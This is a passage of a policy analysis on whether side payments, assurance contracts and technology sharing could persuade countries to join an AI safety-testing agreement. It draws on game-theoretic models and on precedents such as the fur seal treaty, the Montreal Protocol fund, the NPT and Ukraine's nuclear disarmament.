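One remedy is a minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only when a set number of countries have joined. If the treaty needs all five countries, each gains 6 by signing and gets nothing by refusing. Bova and colleagues propose the same device for AI companies, calling it an assurance contract. A company's pledge would bind it only after all its competitors had signed, so signing makes sense for any company that would be better off if everyone joined than if nobody did.

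The clause is weak because the other countries may not stick to it after one refuses. The remaining four can still gain 4 each by paying 10, so they will be tempted to rewrite the clause and go ahead. A country that expects this will stay out to get 14 without paying. Setting the threshold at three would remove the temptation, since two countries cannot go ahead alone, but the payers would gain almost nothing and the countries would still have to settle which three should pay.

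Matching contributions instead lower the price each country pays per unit of testing. Suppose A can test its models one at a time, so that 20 buys half the programme. Each unit of money then brings each of the five countries a benefit of 0.35 (14 ÷ 40). A country that pays one unit by itself loses 0.65. If two others have promised to match it, its one unit buys three units of testing, which are worth 1.05 to it, just enough to make paying worthwhile. If all four others match it, the benefit is 1.75. As with promises to cut emissions in proportion to one another, this works only if the countries can't withdraw their promises when payment is due.

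A group with a common budget can avoid much of the trouble. If the five countries were EU members and the EU paid from its own funds, they would only have to argue about the budget once, under rules that already bind them.

### Whether payments can enlarge an agreement

Economists have disagreed since the early 1990s about whether payments can persuade many countries to join a treaty that nobody enforces. The earlier example of ten identical countries shows the difficulty. Each country's tests cost it 100 and benefit every country by 40. Only three countries join, and each gains 20, while each of the seven outsiders gains 120.

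The three members could pay a fourth country to test. Its tests would be worth 120 to them in total and would leave it 60 worse off, so 20 from each member would cover the loss. Each member's gain would rise from 20 to 40. But any of the three original members could then do better by leaving, because the other three testing countries would still find it worthwhile to continue, and the member that left would get 120 instead of 40.

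Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, concluded that members can use part of the gains from cooperation to pay others to join, but that this requires some form of commitment. With enough commitment, all countries might cooperate. If the three founders in the example could bind themselves to stay, they could pay the seven outsiders 60 each. All ten countries would then test, and the world's gain would rise from 900 to 3,000. Each founder would end up with 160 and each paid country with 360, so the founders would have to accept less than half of what each country they paid would receive.

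Their later review, *International Environmental Agreements* (1997), distinguishes between profitability and stability, which negotiators can easily confuse. An agreement is profitable if its members are better off than they would be without one. A payment can easily make an agreement profitable but leave it unstable, because no member has been given a reason to stay.

Finus objects that this result follows "(almost) trivially" from the assumption. Countries that will cooperate whatever their interests can of course build a larger coalition, but assuming such countries exist is inconsistent with a theory of self-enforcing treaties, as Carraro and Siniscalco had acknowledged. Commitment could still come from outside the treaty. In *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*, Petrakis and Xepapadeas (1993) suppose that some countries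 are environmentally conscious enough to bind themselves, and examine when they can pay the less concerned ones to join. In AI, domestic law might provide this commitment. The EU could not quickly drop its testing rules just because a rival had left an agreement. But no government has passed a law committing it to pay for other countries' tests, and signing the Call for Control is not equivalent to passing one.

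Hoel and Schneider (1997), in *Incentives to participate in an international environmental agreement*, modelled an agreement whose members may pay outsiders to cut emissions. Countries have some reason to join unpaid, such as their reputation, but the prospect of payment makes staying out more attractive. Suppose country D would lose 40 by testing and 50 in reputation by refusing to join. With no payment on offer, it joins and loses 40. If the members then offer 55 to any outsider that tests, D does better by staying out, because it loses 40 and 50 but receives 55, for a total of −35. The members then pay for tests that D would otherwise have done unpaid.

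If enough countries hold out for payment, the money runs short and some tests don't take place. Hoel and Schneider found that when the incentive to hold out is strong, payments can increase total emissions. Similarly, a fund that paid for new access could damage the voluntary access that CAISI and AISI already have, by giving American developers and their government a reason to suspend it first. To avoid this, the payers could measure each country's extra effort against what it was doing before they announced the fund, and pay only countries that join by a fixed date.

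Barrett, in *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001), was more hopeful about payments between very different countries, because those with the most at stake may be unable to count on others to continue if they leave. This gives them a reason to stay even without a commitment, whereas a payer among similar countries can leave and count on the others to continue.

In another example with ten countries, testing again costs each country 100, but two exposed countries gain 60 from each country's tests while the other eight gain only 2. The two exposed countries will test together, gaining 20 each. None of the others will test unpaid, since each would lose 98. But each additional country's tests are worth 120 to the exposed pair, so the pair gains by paying that country 98 to test. If they pay all eight, each of the two ends up with 108 (600 in benefits, minus 100 for its own tests and 392 in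 payments). Neither leaves, because all testing would then stop and it would get nothing. The remaining exposed country would gain only 60 from any country's tests, which is less than the 98 it would have to pay another country or the 100 its own tests would cost.

Payments raise the world's gain from 72 to 360 in this example, without any prior commitment. But their effect can depend on how countries differ. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008), in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, examined countries that differed either in the cost of cutting pollution or in the damage they suffered from it. Without side payments, neither difference had an important effect on cooperation. With side payments, larger differences in damage led to more cooperation, but larger differences in cost did not.

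AI fits Barrett's case in one respect, because with so few host countries, the payers know whom they need to pay. But Barrett's case has only a few payers, each of them indispensable. Well over a hundred countries would benefit from American or Chinese tests, and nearly all of them could drop out of a fund without ending it. The theory therefore suggests that a small group of large payers, such as the EU and Japan, would work better than a worldwide fund. It also suggests that they should pay for tests of specific models that would stop without their money, so that each payer can see what would be lost if it withdrew.

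### When countries hide their costs

So far, B has known that A needs 40. In practice, A knows its own costs better than B does and has an incentive to exaggerate them. Suppose B thinks A's loss is equally likely to be 40 or 65. If B offers 65, A always accepts and B gains 5. If B offers 40, A accepts only half the time, but B then gains 30, for an average of 15. B does better on average with the low offer, even though half the time it loses a deal that would have benefited both countries.

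An arbitrator could fix this by setting the payment at 67, which both countries would accept whatever A's true loss. That works only because everyone knows B's benefit of 70 exceeds any loss A could have. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation and can't be sure that a trade is worthwhile. They proved that, because each side can gain by misstating its valuation, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a trade whenever both would gain, unless an outsider subsidises the trade or someone can force the two to take part.

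The loss can be large. Suppose A's cost of joining and B's benefit could each be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Even under the best possible procedure, the two reach a deal only if B's benefit exceeds A's cost by at least 25. If B's benefit is 70, they reach a deal when A's cost is 40, but when it is 50 they fail and lose a joint gain of 20.

Governments can reduce the doubt by gathering more information before they bargain. Spending on staff and computing for tests is fairly easy to audit, and negotiators can compare it with the budgets of institutes such as CAISI and AISI. Delay and lost sales are much harder to check, because nobody can observe what a developer would have sold without a test. A fund could pay a fixed rate, based on past sales of similar models, for each week that a developer holds back a model. The rate would often be wrong, but a country could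 not raise it by exaggerating its losses.

Uncertainty does less harm when it affects every country alike. Kolstad, in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, measured the difficulty of an agreement by the side payments needed to make it worthwhile for every country, and found in a simple model that uncertainty about costs and benefits made agreement easier. If neither country in the base example knew which of them would host the developer, each would have an even chance of losing 40 or gaining 70. That is an average gain of 15, so both would sign without a side payment. Countries already know who hosts today's leading developers, but they may not know who will lead in robotics or some later kind of AI, which is a reason to agree on rules for those systems early.

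### Should the leader pay or be paid?

In the base example, the country with the developer receives the money. When both countries have developers and one is ahead, two analyses of AI races reach opposite conclusions about who should pay.

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a race between two states in which the leader pays the laggard with technology. Research costs each state 1 per period, and discoveries accumulate one at a time. Both states benefit from discoveries they both hold, but only the leader benefits from those it alone holds. Any new discovery may produce transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then receives a prize in every later period, and the loser bears a continuing cost. Research can also cause a failure that harms both states.

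Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is certain to win the race, and the laggard gets a growing stock of safe technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures, because only one of them is experimenting. If either breaks the deal, the race resumes permanently.

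Whether the leader and the laggard agree to the deal depends on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's worked cases, a state has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period of research, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the decisive one. The loser loses 4 per period and the winner gains 1. With a gap of two discoveries, both states accept the deal. With a gap of one, the laggard refuses because it has too good a chance of winning. With a gap of three or more, the leader refuses because it has too little to fear. If the loser loses only 1 per period, the leader refuses at every gap. High stakes can therefore make cooperation possible by giving the leader a reason to compensate a close rival for cooperating.

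That pattern depends on how large the benefits of everyday AI advances are. If they are small enough, a laggard that is far behind gives up or takes the deal, and a wide gap makes peace easier. If they are very large, no deal is possible, whatever the gap. A "discovery" in the model also doesn't correspond to a number of months or a difference in test scores, so the model can't be used to work out whether the United States and China are currently two or three discoveries apart.

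Stafford and Trager also explain why cash may fail where sharing technology works. If the leader pays only money, its lead grows with every discovery until the laggard is too far behind to race and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to quit the deal shortly before that point. The leader foresees that and plans to stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the deal fails from the start. A lump sum also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Cash can work in other cases, and in some it is the only thing that does. Technology has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive one is probably far off.

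*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points the other way. Aarne and Petrie (2025) model an agreement under which both sides hold back and the present balance of power continues. They set the value of this outcome to each side at 1, and the value of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If V is the value of winning, p the risk that the race ends in catastrophe and w a country's chance of winning if it races, it prefers the agreement when

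V(1 − p)w < 1

They consider it reasonable to assume that V is at most 1.5 and p is at least 10 percent. The figure for p draws partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 percent. With V at 1.5 and p at 10 percent, a country keeps to the agreement if breaking it would give it less than a 74 percent chance of winning.

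A leader may start with better odds than that. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 1.08 to it (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8), slightly more than the agreement. It would still sign without payment if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent. Otherwise, Aarne and Petrie suggest, the laggard could offer concessions. Racing is worth only 0.27 to the laggard, so it could give up as much as 0.73 to gain the agreement, and the leader needs just over 0.08. If a concession is worth about as much to the leader as the laggard gives up, a wide range of concessions would leave both better off than racing.

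The result depends heavily on V. If both countries value winning at 3, the leader needs concessions worth 1.16 and the laggard can offer only 0.46, so they race. Losing to a rival is also no better than a catastrophe in the model. Most governments would probably prefer a Chinese or American victory to the end of civilisation, and including this preference in the model would make racing more attractive to both sides.

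| | Stafford and Trager | Aarne and Petrie |
|---|---|---|
| What the agreement does | The laggard stops and the leader goes on to win | Both hold back and the balance of power stays as it is |
| Who gives up the chance to win | The laggard | Both, but the leader's chance was better |
| Direction of payment | Leader to laggard, in technology | Laggard to leader, in concessions, if the leader needs them |
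| Example | Deal at a gap of two discoveries, but not at one or at three or more | A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning signs unpaid if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 17 percent |

The two analyses disagree because they describe different agreements. Payment should go to whichever country the agreement leaves worse off, and that depends on its terms. If the United States and China both had to hold back new models for three months, the American lead might shrink, and China would have a reason to compensate the United States. If the agreement only required Chinese developers to run tests that American developers already run voluntarily, China would bear most of the extra cost, and the United States would have a reason to pay.

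*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes the calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, the number of months the leader could stop completely and still be ahead. A follower that learns from the leader's work may need much less than six months to cover ground that took the leader six. A negotiator who set compensation by the calendar lag could therefore offer too little, because how much the leader loses by waiting also depends on how fast the follower can catch up.

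Leaders also have a safety reason to help laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, analyse a case in which a hostile laggard close behind the leader cuts corners on safety, and helping the laggard catch up lowers the shared risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that sharing safety knowledge can signal that a state wants to avoid a race, and that if one state offered a working method for keeping AI under control, others would probably adopt it. But knowledge shared only for these reasons would not be a side payment.

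Countries could also agree on a payment before they know who will owe it. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, in which AI companies promise to donate a large share of any extreme profits to good causes. Their model assumes that companies trade safety for speed and that a disaster destroys everyone's prize. Suppose each company values a rival's victory at a fifth of its own, and one company is slightly ahead. Without the clause, the leader might take enough risks to cut its chance of avoiding disaster to 25 percent. If all the companies pledge half of the prize to causes they value half as much as their own profits, they lose less when a rival wins, so the leader takes fewer risks and that chance rises to 37.5 percent. As a share of the prize's full value to the winner, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.28, even after the donation, and each loser's rises from 0.05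 to 0.13.

States could make a similar pledge to share the gains from advanced AI with one another, but collecting the money would be difficult. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with windfall profits might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A state that had won the race to develop advanced AI would be even harder to sue.

### Can anyone buy a leading state?

One objection to such payments is that the United States and China are too rich to care about the sums other countries could offer. This is largely true of payments towards the cost of running tests. The US government could easily pay for even IFP's most complete design for CAISI, so a foreign contribution of that size would have little effect on its decision to join.

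A government that believes the winner of the race will dominate the world would want more compensation for falling behind than any group of countries could raise. If V is 3 in Aarne and Petrie's model, no concession the laggard can offer is enough, and adding a few smaller payers would not make up the difference.

Between these extremes, the leader needs to receive only the difference between what it expects outside the agreement and what it expects inside, not the full value of its lead. In the earlier two-country game, each country gained 100 when both tested, but A would refuse if it valued its lost lead at 150. B could bring A in by paying it 50, a third of what A thought the lead was worth. B would keep the other 50 of its gain, plus whatever it gained by catching up.

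Fear of the danger from frontier AI can be enough to make a country join without payment. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models rivals that can race or keep to a slower, safer pace. If the danger is too small compared with the gains from speed, restraint never lasts. If the danger is large enough, restraint can last no matter how long each side takes to notice that the other has cheated. At intermediate levels, it can last only if they notice quickly. Racing remains a possible outcome in every case, because neither side wants to slow down alone. A side payment is most useful for persuading a government that takes the danger seriously, but not quite seriously enough to sign without one.

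Even then, a leading state may want something other than money. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 role-playing games, almost 200 hours of play, in which participants acted as governments and AI companies. The losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. The facilitators came to think that good outcomes often required an agreement guaranteeing that states with opposing ideologies would keep their autonomy. This is three facilitators' reading of a game they helped to run, so it is weak evidence of how real presidents would act. But it fits what Chinese and American officials have argued about: chips, tariffs and who will be ahead.

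Foreign money might also work better if it went to the developer instead of the treasury, because the developer is the group most able to block ratification. B's public agencies could promise to buy models that had passed the tests, which would be easier to defend to B's taxpayers than a cash transfer.

Cash alone is more likely to work with countries that host smaller developers. These countries have no lead to protect, so their losses would be mostly testing costs and delayed sales, which other governments could afford to cover. Their participation would matter more if the United States and China agreed to hold back dangerous models, since a single release elsewhere could undo the benefit of that restraint.

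## Past treaties that paid countries to join

For more than a century, governments have offered one another benefits to join treaties, including seal skins, factory equipment, reactors, nuclear fuel and promises of protection. The results range from the recovery of a seal herd to the invasion of Ukraine, which had given up its nuclear weapons.

### Seal skins for Canada and Japan

The fur seals of the North Pacific breed on a few islands. In 1911 the United States owned the Pribilof Islands, Russia the Commander Islands, and Japan a small island off Sakhalin. But anyone with a ship could hunt the seals at sea, and Canadian and Japanese crews did much of this hunting, which the treaties call pelagic sealing. It was wasteful because many of the seals that hunters shot sank before anyone could reach them, and others were nursing females whose pups then starved. Hunters on land could pick out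 young males, which the herd could spare because one adult male mates with many females.

Moving the whole hunt onto land would therefore produce more skins in the long run. But the owners of the islands would get all the extra skins, while the sealers at sea would lose their business.

A first attempt to stop them failed. The United States, Japan and Russia signed a convention in 1897, but its minimum-participation clause meant it could take effect only if Great Britain, which conducted Canada's foreign relations, also joined. Britain rejected it, according to the University of Oregon's *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*. The clause had given Britain no reason to join.

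In 1911 the four countries signed the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, which banned their citizens from hunting seals at sea north of the 30th parallel. In return, the United States and Russia each promised Canada 15 percent of the skins taken on their islands, and Japan another 15 percent. If the Americans took 20,000 skins in a season, Canada and Japan would receive 3,000 each and the United States would keep 14,000. Japan promised 10 percent of its own, smaller harvest to each of the other three.

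The herds needed time to recover, so the sealers' countries could expect few skins at first. The United States therefore paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each as an advance, which it would recover by keeping some of their later skins. It also guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 skins a year, which raised their share whenever the American harvest fell below about 6,700. If the United States stopped the commercial hunt, it owed each of them $10,000 a year, which it could recover with 4 percent interest when hunting resumed. Most of the cash was therefore a loan, and the lasting payment was the share of the skins, which would be worth more to Canada and Japan if the herd grew.

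The treaty also had to protect the recipients against an owner that stopped hunting to avoid sharing. Russia and Japan could suspend their hunts freely only during the first five years. For the next ten, they had to take at least 5 percent of the seals on their islands each year, unless the herd was too small or had too few young males. The United States could stop at any time, but it then owed the $10,000 unless an official count found fewer than 100,000 seals.

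The treaty combined payments with enforcement at sea and trade restrictions. Any member's navy could seize a ship caught sealing at sea, but only the ship's own country could try the crew. Members closed their ports to sealers and banned imports of skins that lacked an official mark from the country that owned the breeding grounds. London was the main market for sealskins, and the treaty used London prices to value them. With that market closed to unmarked skins, a crew from a country outside the treaty would have struggled to sell its catch.

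Congress stopped the commercial hunt on the Pribilofs for five years from 1912. The American herd grew from roughly 200,000 to well over a million by 1940. That year Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, complaining that the seals were eating fish its own crews could have caught, and the treaty lapsed in 1941. As the herd recovered, Japan lost more fish to the seals, but its percentage of the skins stayed the same. In 1957 the United States, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union signed the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*, which again gave Canada and Japan a share of the skins.

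Payment was probably necessary in 1911, because Canada had no breeding islands and a ban without a share of the skins would have ended its sealing industry and given it nothing in return. It is less clear that payment was enough. The import ban and the right to seize ships also made cheating less profitable, and overhunting had already made sealing at sea less valuable and so cheaper to buy out.

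Like the fur seal treaty of 1911, a testing agreement would depend on a few countries that can easily identify one another. But an official on the Pribilof Islands could count out 15 percent of the skins, whereas the main benefit of safety tests is preventing attacks and accidents, which nobody can divide up and deliver. The sealing countries also had a cheap substitute for hunting at sea, since hunters on land could supply the same skins with less waste. Sealing was a minor industry in all four countries. Russia and Japan had been at war six years earlier, but seal skins had no military value, so neither had to fear what the other would do with its share.

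### The Montreal Protocol and its fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Rich countries had caused most of the damage. Developing countries used little of these chemicals, and the Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, but China and India expected to make many more refrigerators and did not want to pay more for them. If they had stayed out, their growing use of these chemicals could eventually have cancelled much of what the other countries achieved.

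The members of the Montreal Protocol met in London in June 1990 and created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' costs of complying with the treaty. They gave it $160 million for its first three years and agreed to add up to $80 million if more countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

#### What the fund pays for

Under Article 10 of the Protocol, rich countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance. A committee of donor and recipient governments, not the country claiming the money, decides which costs count and sets limits on them. Both the United States and China sat on the committee in 2025.

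The committee's latest rules cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older chemicals. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, so the members agreed in Kigali in 2016 to reduce them too. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) lists the payment limits. A factory that makes household refrigerators can generally receive up to $13.76 per kilogram of HFCs it stops using, so one that uses 50 tonnes a year could receive up to $688,000. The limit for foam makers is $9 per kilogram, and small companies get more.

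Chemical producers can claim for profits lost by closing a plant or cutting production, and for the costs of dismantling the plant and compensating its workers. The payment for lost profits is the closest precedent for paying an AI developer for lost sales. However, the committee can base a producer's payment on the plant's known capacity and the product's market price, while nobody knows what an unreleased AI model would have earned.

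The rules also limit opportunities to profit from the fund. Production capacity does not qualify if it was installed after 1 January 2020, or after 1 January 2024 in a second group of countries. Without a cut-off date, a company could build an HFC factory in order to be paid to convert it. A fixed date for joining a testing fund would discourage similar schemes.

The committee pays some companies twice. A manufacturer that took the fund's money to replace CFCs with HFCs can apply again to replace the HFCs. The second payment is reasonable because the members changed their requirements, but it means a fund can't assume that any payment will be the last. A fund for AI testing would have the same problem, because the tests would change with every generation of models.

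The fund pays countries in instalments. To receive money for its HFC plan, a country must promise to cut its HFC use by at least 10 percent without asking for more money to reach that target. Before each new instalment, the country reports on what it did with the previous one and submits a work plan for the next.

#### Contributions and results

By May 2025 the fund had received $5.06 billion in 34 years, or about $150 million a year. Anthropic's operating expenses last year were more than twice the 34-year total. The committee had approved $4.28 billion for 10,198 projects, including about a tenth for the agencies that manage them. UNEP reports that these projects eliminated 498,605 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by how much each harms the ozone layer, slightly more than the 488,766 tonnes planned. The approved funding works out to about $8,600 a tonne, which somewhat overstates the cost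 because some of the money went to HFCs and unfinished work.

According to the Multilateral Fund's *Replenishment*, the fund's budget stayed between $450 million and $573 million in every three-year period from 1994 to 2023. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* then set a budget of $965 million for 2024–2026, but most of the increase was money left over from earlier years, and new contributions came to $525.6 million.

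Donors' new contributions have since fallen by almost a third. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million is new, the Ozone Secretariat reported. The Protocol's technical panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, so the agreed sum covers 41 to 58 percent of the need. The secretariat nevertheless calls the sum adequate. A shortfall matters because, under Article 5, developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on the promised money and technology, which gives them grounds for doing less if donors don't pay.

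The secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Vietnam joined in 1994, after the fund opened, and has stopped using CFCs and halons, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026).

#### Money and trade restrictions

IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) credits the fund with a large part of the Protocol's success. IGSD is an environmental advocacy group, and it published the report the month donors were deciding how much to give, so its claim needs independent support.

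The order of events is the best evidence that the promise of money influenced China and India's decisions to join the Montreal Protocol. The treaty had included trade restrictions against non-members since 1987. Under Article 4, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and later to stop exporting CFCs to them. It also provided for bans on products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more producers joined, a country that stayed out would have fewer suppliers and customers. China and India knew about these rules but joined only after other countries had promised money.

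That doesn't prove that payments alone would have worked. The trade restrictions were only starting to take effect in 1990, and countries that expected to lose trade had a reason to accept a smaller payment. Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), treats the two as complements, because the restrictions deterred countries from staying out while the payments made joining acceptable to poorer ones. New chemicals also helped. By the late 1980s American companies expected to sell replacements for CFCs, so the treaty created a market for them as well as imposing costs.

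The fund's effect is harder to see in the recent figures for HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that developing countries' production and use of HFCs began to fall in 2023, and that 91 of them now have approved plans worth $174.5 million. But by May 2025 funded projects had eliminated only 895 of the 12,180 tonnes of HFCs they were approved to eliminate, so completed projects are unlikely to explain much of the fall. Import limits that countries adopted to comply may explain more. Some countries may also have bought extra HFCs between 2020 and 2022, because use in those years set the baseline for their later limits.

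#### What carries over to AI

Like ozone-depleting chemicals, dangerous AI models can harm people far from the country that made them, and in both cases a few producers matter most. The cost of running safety tests is also tiny compared with the wealth of the countries involved, although the cost of delaying a leading model may not be.

The Montreal Protocol's great advantage is that the chemicals it controls can be measured in kilograms. A kilogram of a given CFC does the same damage every year, but the measures proposed for AI go out of date. Scholefield and colleagues report that the proposals expect governments to revise their thresholds regularly, because better algorithms let developers build a given model with less computing. One draft treaty provides for a review at least once a year, and two researchers suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. A week of delay is perhaps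 the closest equivalent to a kilogram in AI testing, but counting weeks would not show whether the tests were any good.

Scientists find more HFC-23, a by-product of making a common refrigerant, in the atmosphere than countries' reports can explain. In November 2026 the Protocol's members responded by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more research. Measuring the atmosphere gives scientists an independent check on what governments report, but no comparable check would reveal that a company had skipped a test of a model it uses privately.

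Refrigerator makers could switch to another chemical and keep selling refrigerators, but an AI developer cannot replace the months it spends waiting for test results. The donors also had little reason to fear the technology they were paying for, such as new equipment for a Chinese refrigerator factory, whereas better chips for a Chinese AI laboratory might threaten American security.

### Reactors for countries that forgo the bomb

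Nuclear technology is a more dangerous incentive. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them for the time being. These were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member had to agree not to build nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material.

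All members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gained from having fewer nuclear-armed neighbours, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states also kept their lead. In return for the other members forgoing nuclear weapons, the parties promised in Article IV to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses, but they set no amounts or dates. In Article VI, they also promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

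The payment was a weak reason to join because countries could get reactors without joining. In the 1950s, Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor. India never joined the NPT, yet in 2008 the main exporting countries exempted it from their rule against supplying countries that do not accept full inspections. In the participation condition, such exports raise W(out) along with W(in).

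#### Whether nuclear aid restrained weapons programmes

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received such help were more likely to start nuclear weapons programmes and to succeed in them, especially if they faced security threats. Reactors and trained engineers make a bomb cheaper to build, so a government that later feels threatened is more tempted to build one.

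The IAEA's own aid raises the same concern. Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found that countries receiving IAEA help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This includes help with producing and processing reactor fuel, which is closer to bomb-making than uses such as radiation in medicine.

These results could partly reflect which countries ask for help. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to request a reactor. In that case the aid did not create the ambition, though it may have made the bomb easier to build. Nicholas Miller was more reassuring in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), arguing that a civilian programme attracts foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect, and that a country dependent on foreign fuel and equipment has more to lose from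 sanctions.

There is some evidence that the treaty itself restrained its members. Fuhrmann and Lupu, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after trying to account for the fact that countries with little interest in them were more likely to join. But that doesn't show that the offer of nuclear technology persuaded countries to join. For Japan and West Germany, American military protection was probably worth more than help with reactors.

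More specific payments to North Korea delayed the plutonium programme that inspectors could see, but did not prevent it from building a bomb. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, when the Soviet Union offered it reactors. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two working power reactors, which it never received. Inspectors stayed at the site and the freeze lasted until 2002, when the deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to the bomb. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

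#### A closer parallel, and a worse one

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar bargain for AI, with access to advanced chips as the reward. He points out that each export-controlled nuclear-related good is made by 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many of the steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies. He assumes that the best models will keep needing huge amounts of computing, and accepts that the case would be much weaker if they did not.

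In both the nuclear bargain and a testing agreement, the payment that attracts members, whether reactors or advanced chips, can also make them more dangerous. In this important respect, the nuclear bargain is closer to a testing agreement than the ozone one is. The nuclear studies suggest that donors should examine exactly what they provide, because help closely related to the dangerous activity carries more risk than less related help.

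Inspectors can measure nuclear material, and the IAEA checks what is at a plant against the plant's records. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb. Officials could count chips in a similar way, but copying a trained model leaves the original intact, so a count would not reveal the copy. Countries also had no cheap substitute for a bomb unless they could rely on an ally's weapons.

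The NPT also puts its main duty on countries without nuclear weapons, which must not acquire them, and lets the nuclear powers keep theirs. A testing agreement would instead require the most from the countries that lead in AI. Giving technology to other countries would not compensate the United States for slowing its own developers.

### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, along with a larger number of short-range weapons that Russia removed by May 1992. Ukraine held the long-range warheads, but Moscow controlled the codes needed to launch them. To use them as a deterrent, Ukraine would have had to gain control of them and learn to maintain them while its economy was collapsing.

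Ukraine declared in 1990 that it intended to become a non-nuclear state. In 1992 it promised, along with Belarus and Kazakhstan, to join the NPT without nuclear weapons. Its parliament then delayed, asking for compensation and security guarantees. The warheads contained valuable uranium, and neighbouring Russia had not fully accepted Ukraine's independence.

In Moscow in January 1994, the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed that Ukraine would send all the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia for dismantling, and that Russia would send back fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. In the first ten months, Ukraine had to ship at least 200 warheads and Russia had to supply fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to help it supply the fuel, and promised Ukraine at least $175 million towards dismantling missiles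 and related work.

In December 1994 Ukraine joined the NPT. On the same day, in Budapest, the United States, Britain and Russia signed a memorandum promising to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it. They did not promise to defend it, but they agreed to consult one another if a dispute arose over these commitments.

The bargain worked in the narrow sense that the last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996, and compensation probably made it easier for parliament to accept. But Ukraine had declared its aim of giving up the weapons before anyone offered payment, and keeping them would have been expensive and would have isolated it from the West. Mariana Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) also emphasises that the NPT made it hard for a new state to claim a nuclear arsenal and still be accepted by other countries. Payment seems to have affected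 when and on what terms Ukraine gave up the weapons more than whether it did.

#### After the weapons were gone

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, breaking its promise in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders. Ukraine could not take back the warheads it had given up. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money, but the memorandum had not obliged them to.

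While Ukraine was shipping warheads and Russia was shipping fuel, either could stop if the other did. But Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders had to hold long after the last warhead left. By then Ukraine had nothing left to withhold, so Russia could break the promise without losing anything under the bargain.

In a related deal in 1993, Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons and sell it to the United States as fuel for power stations. The programme lasted until 2013, despite several crises between the two governments, because Russia received payment as it delivered the material.

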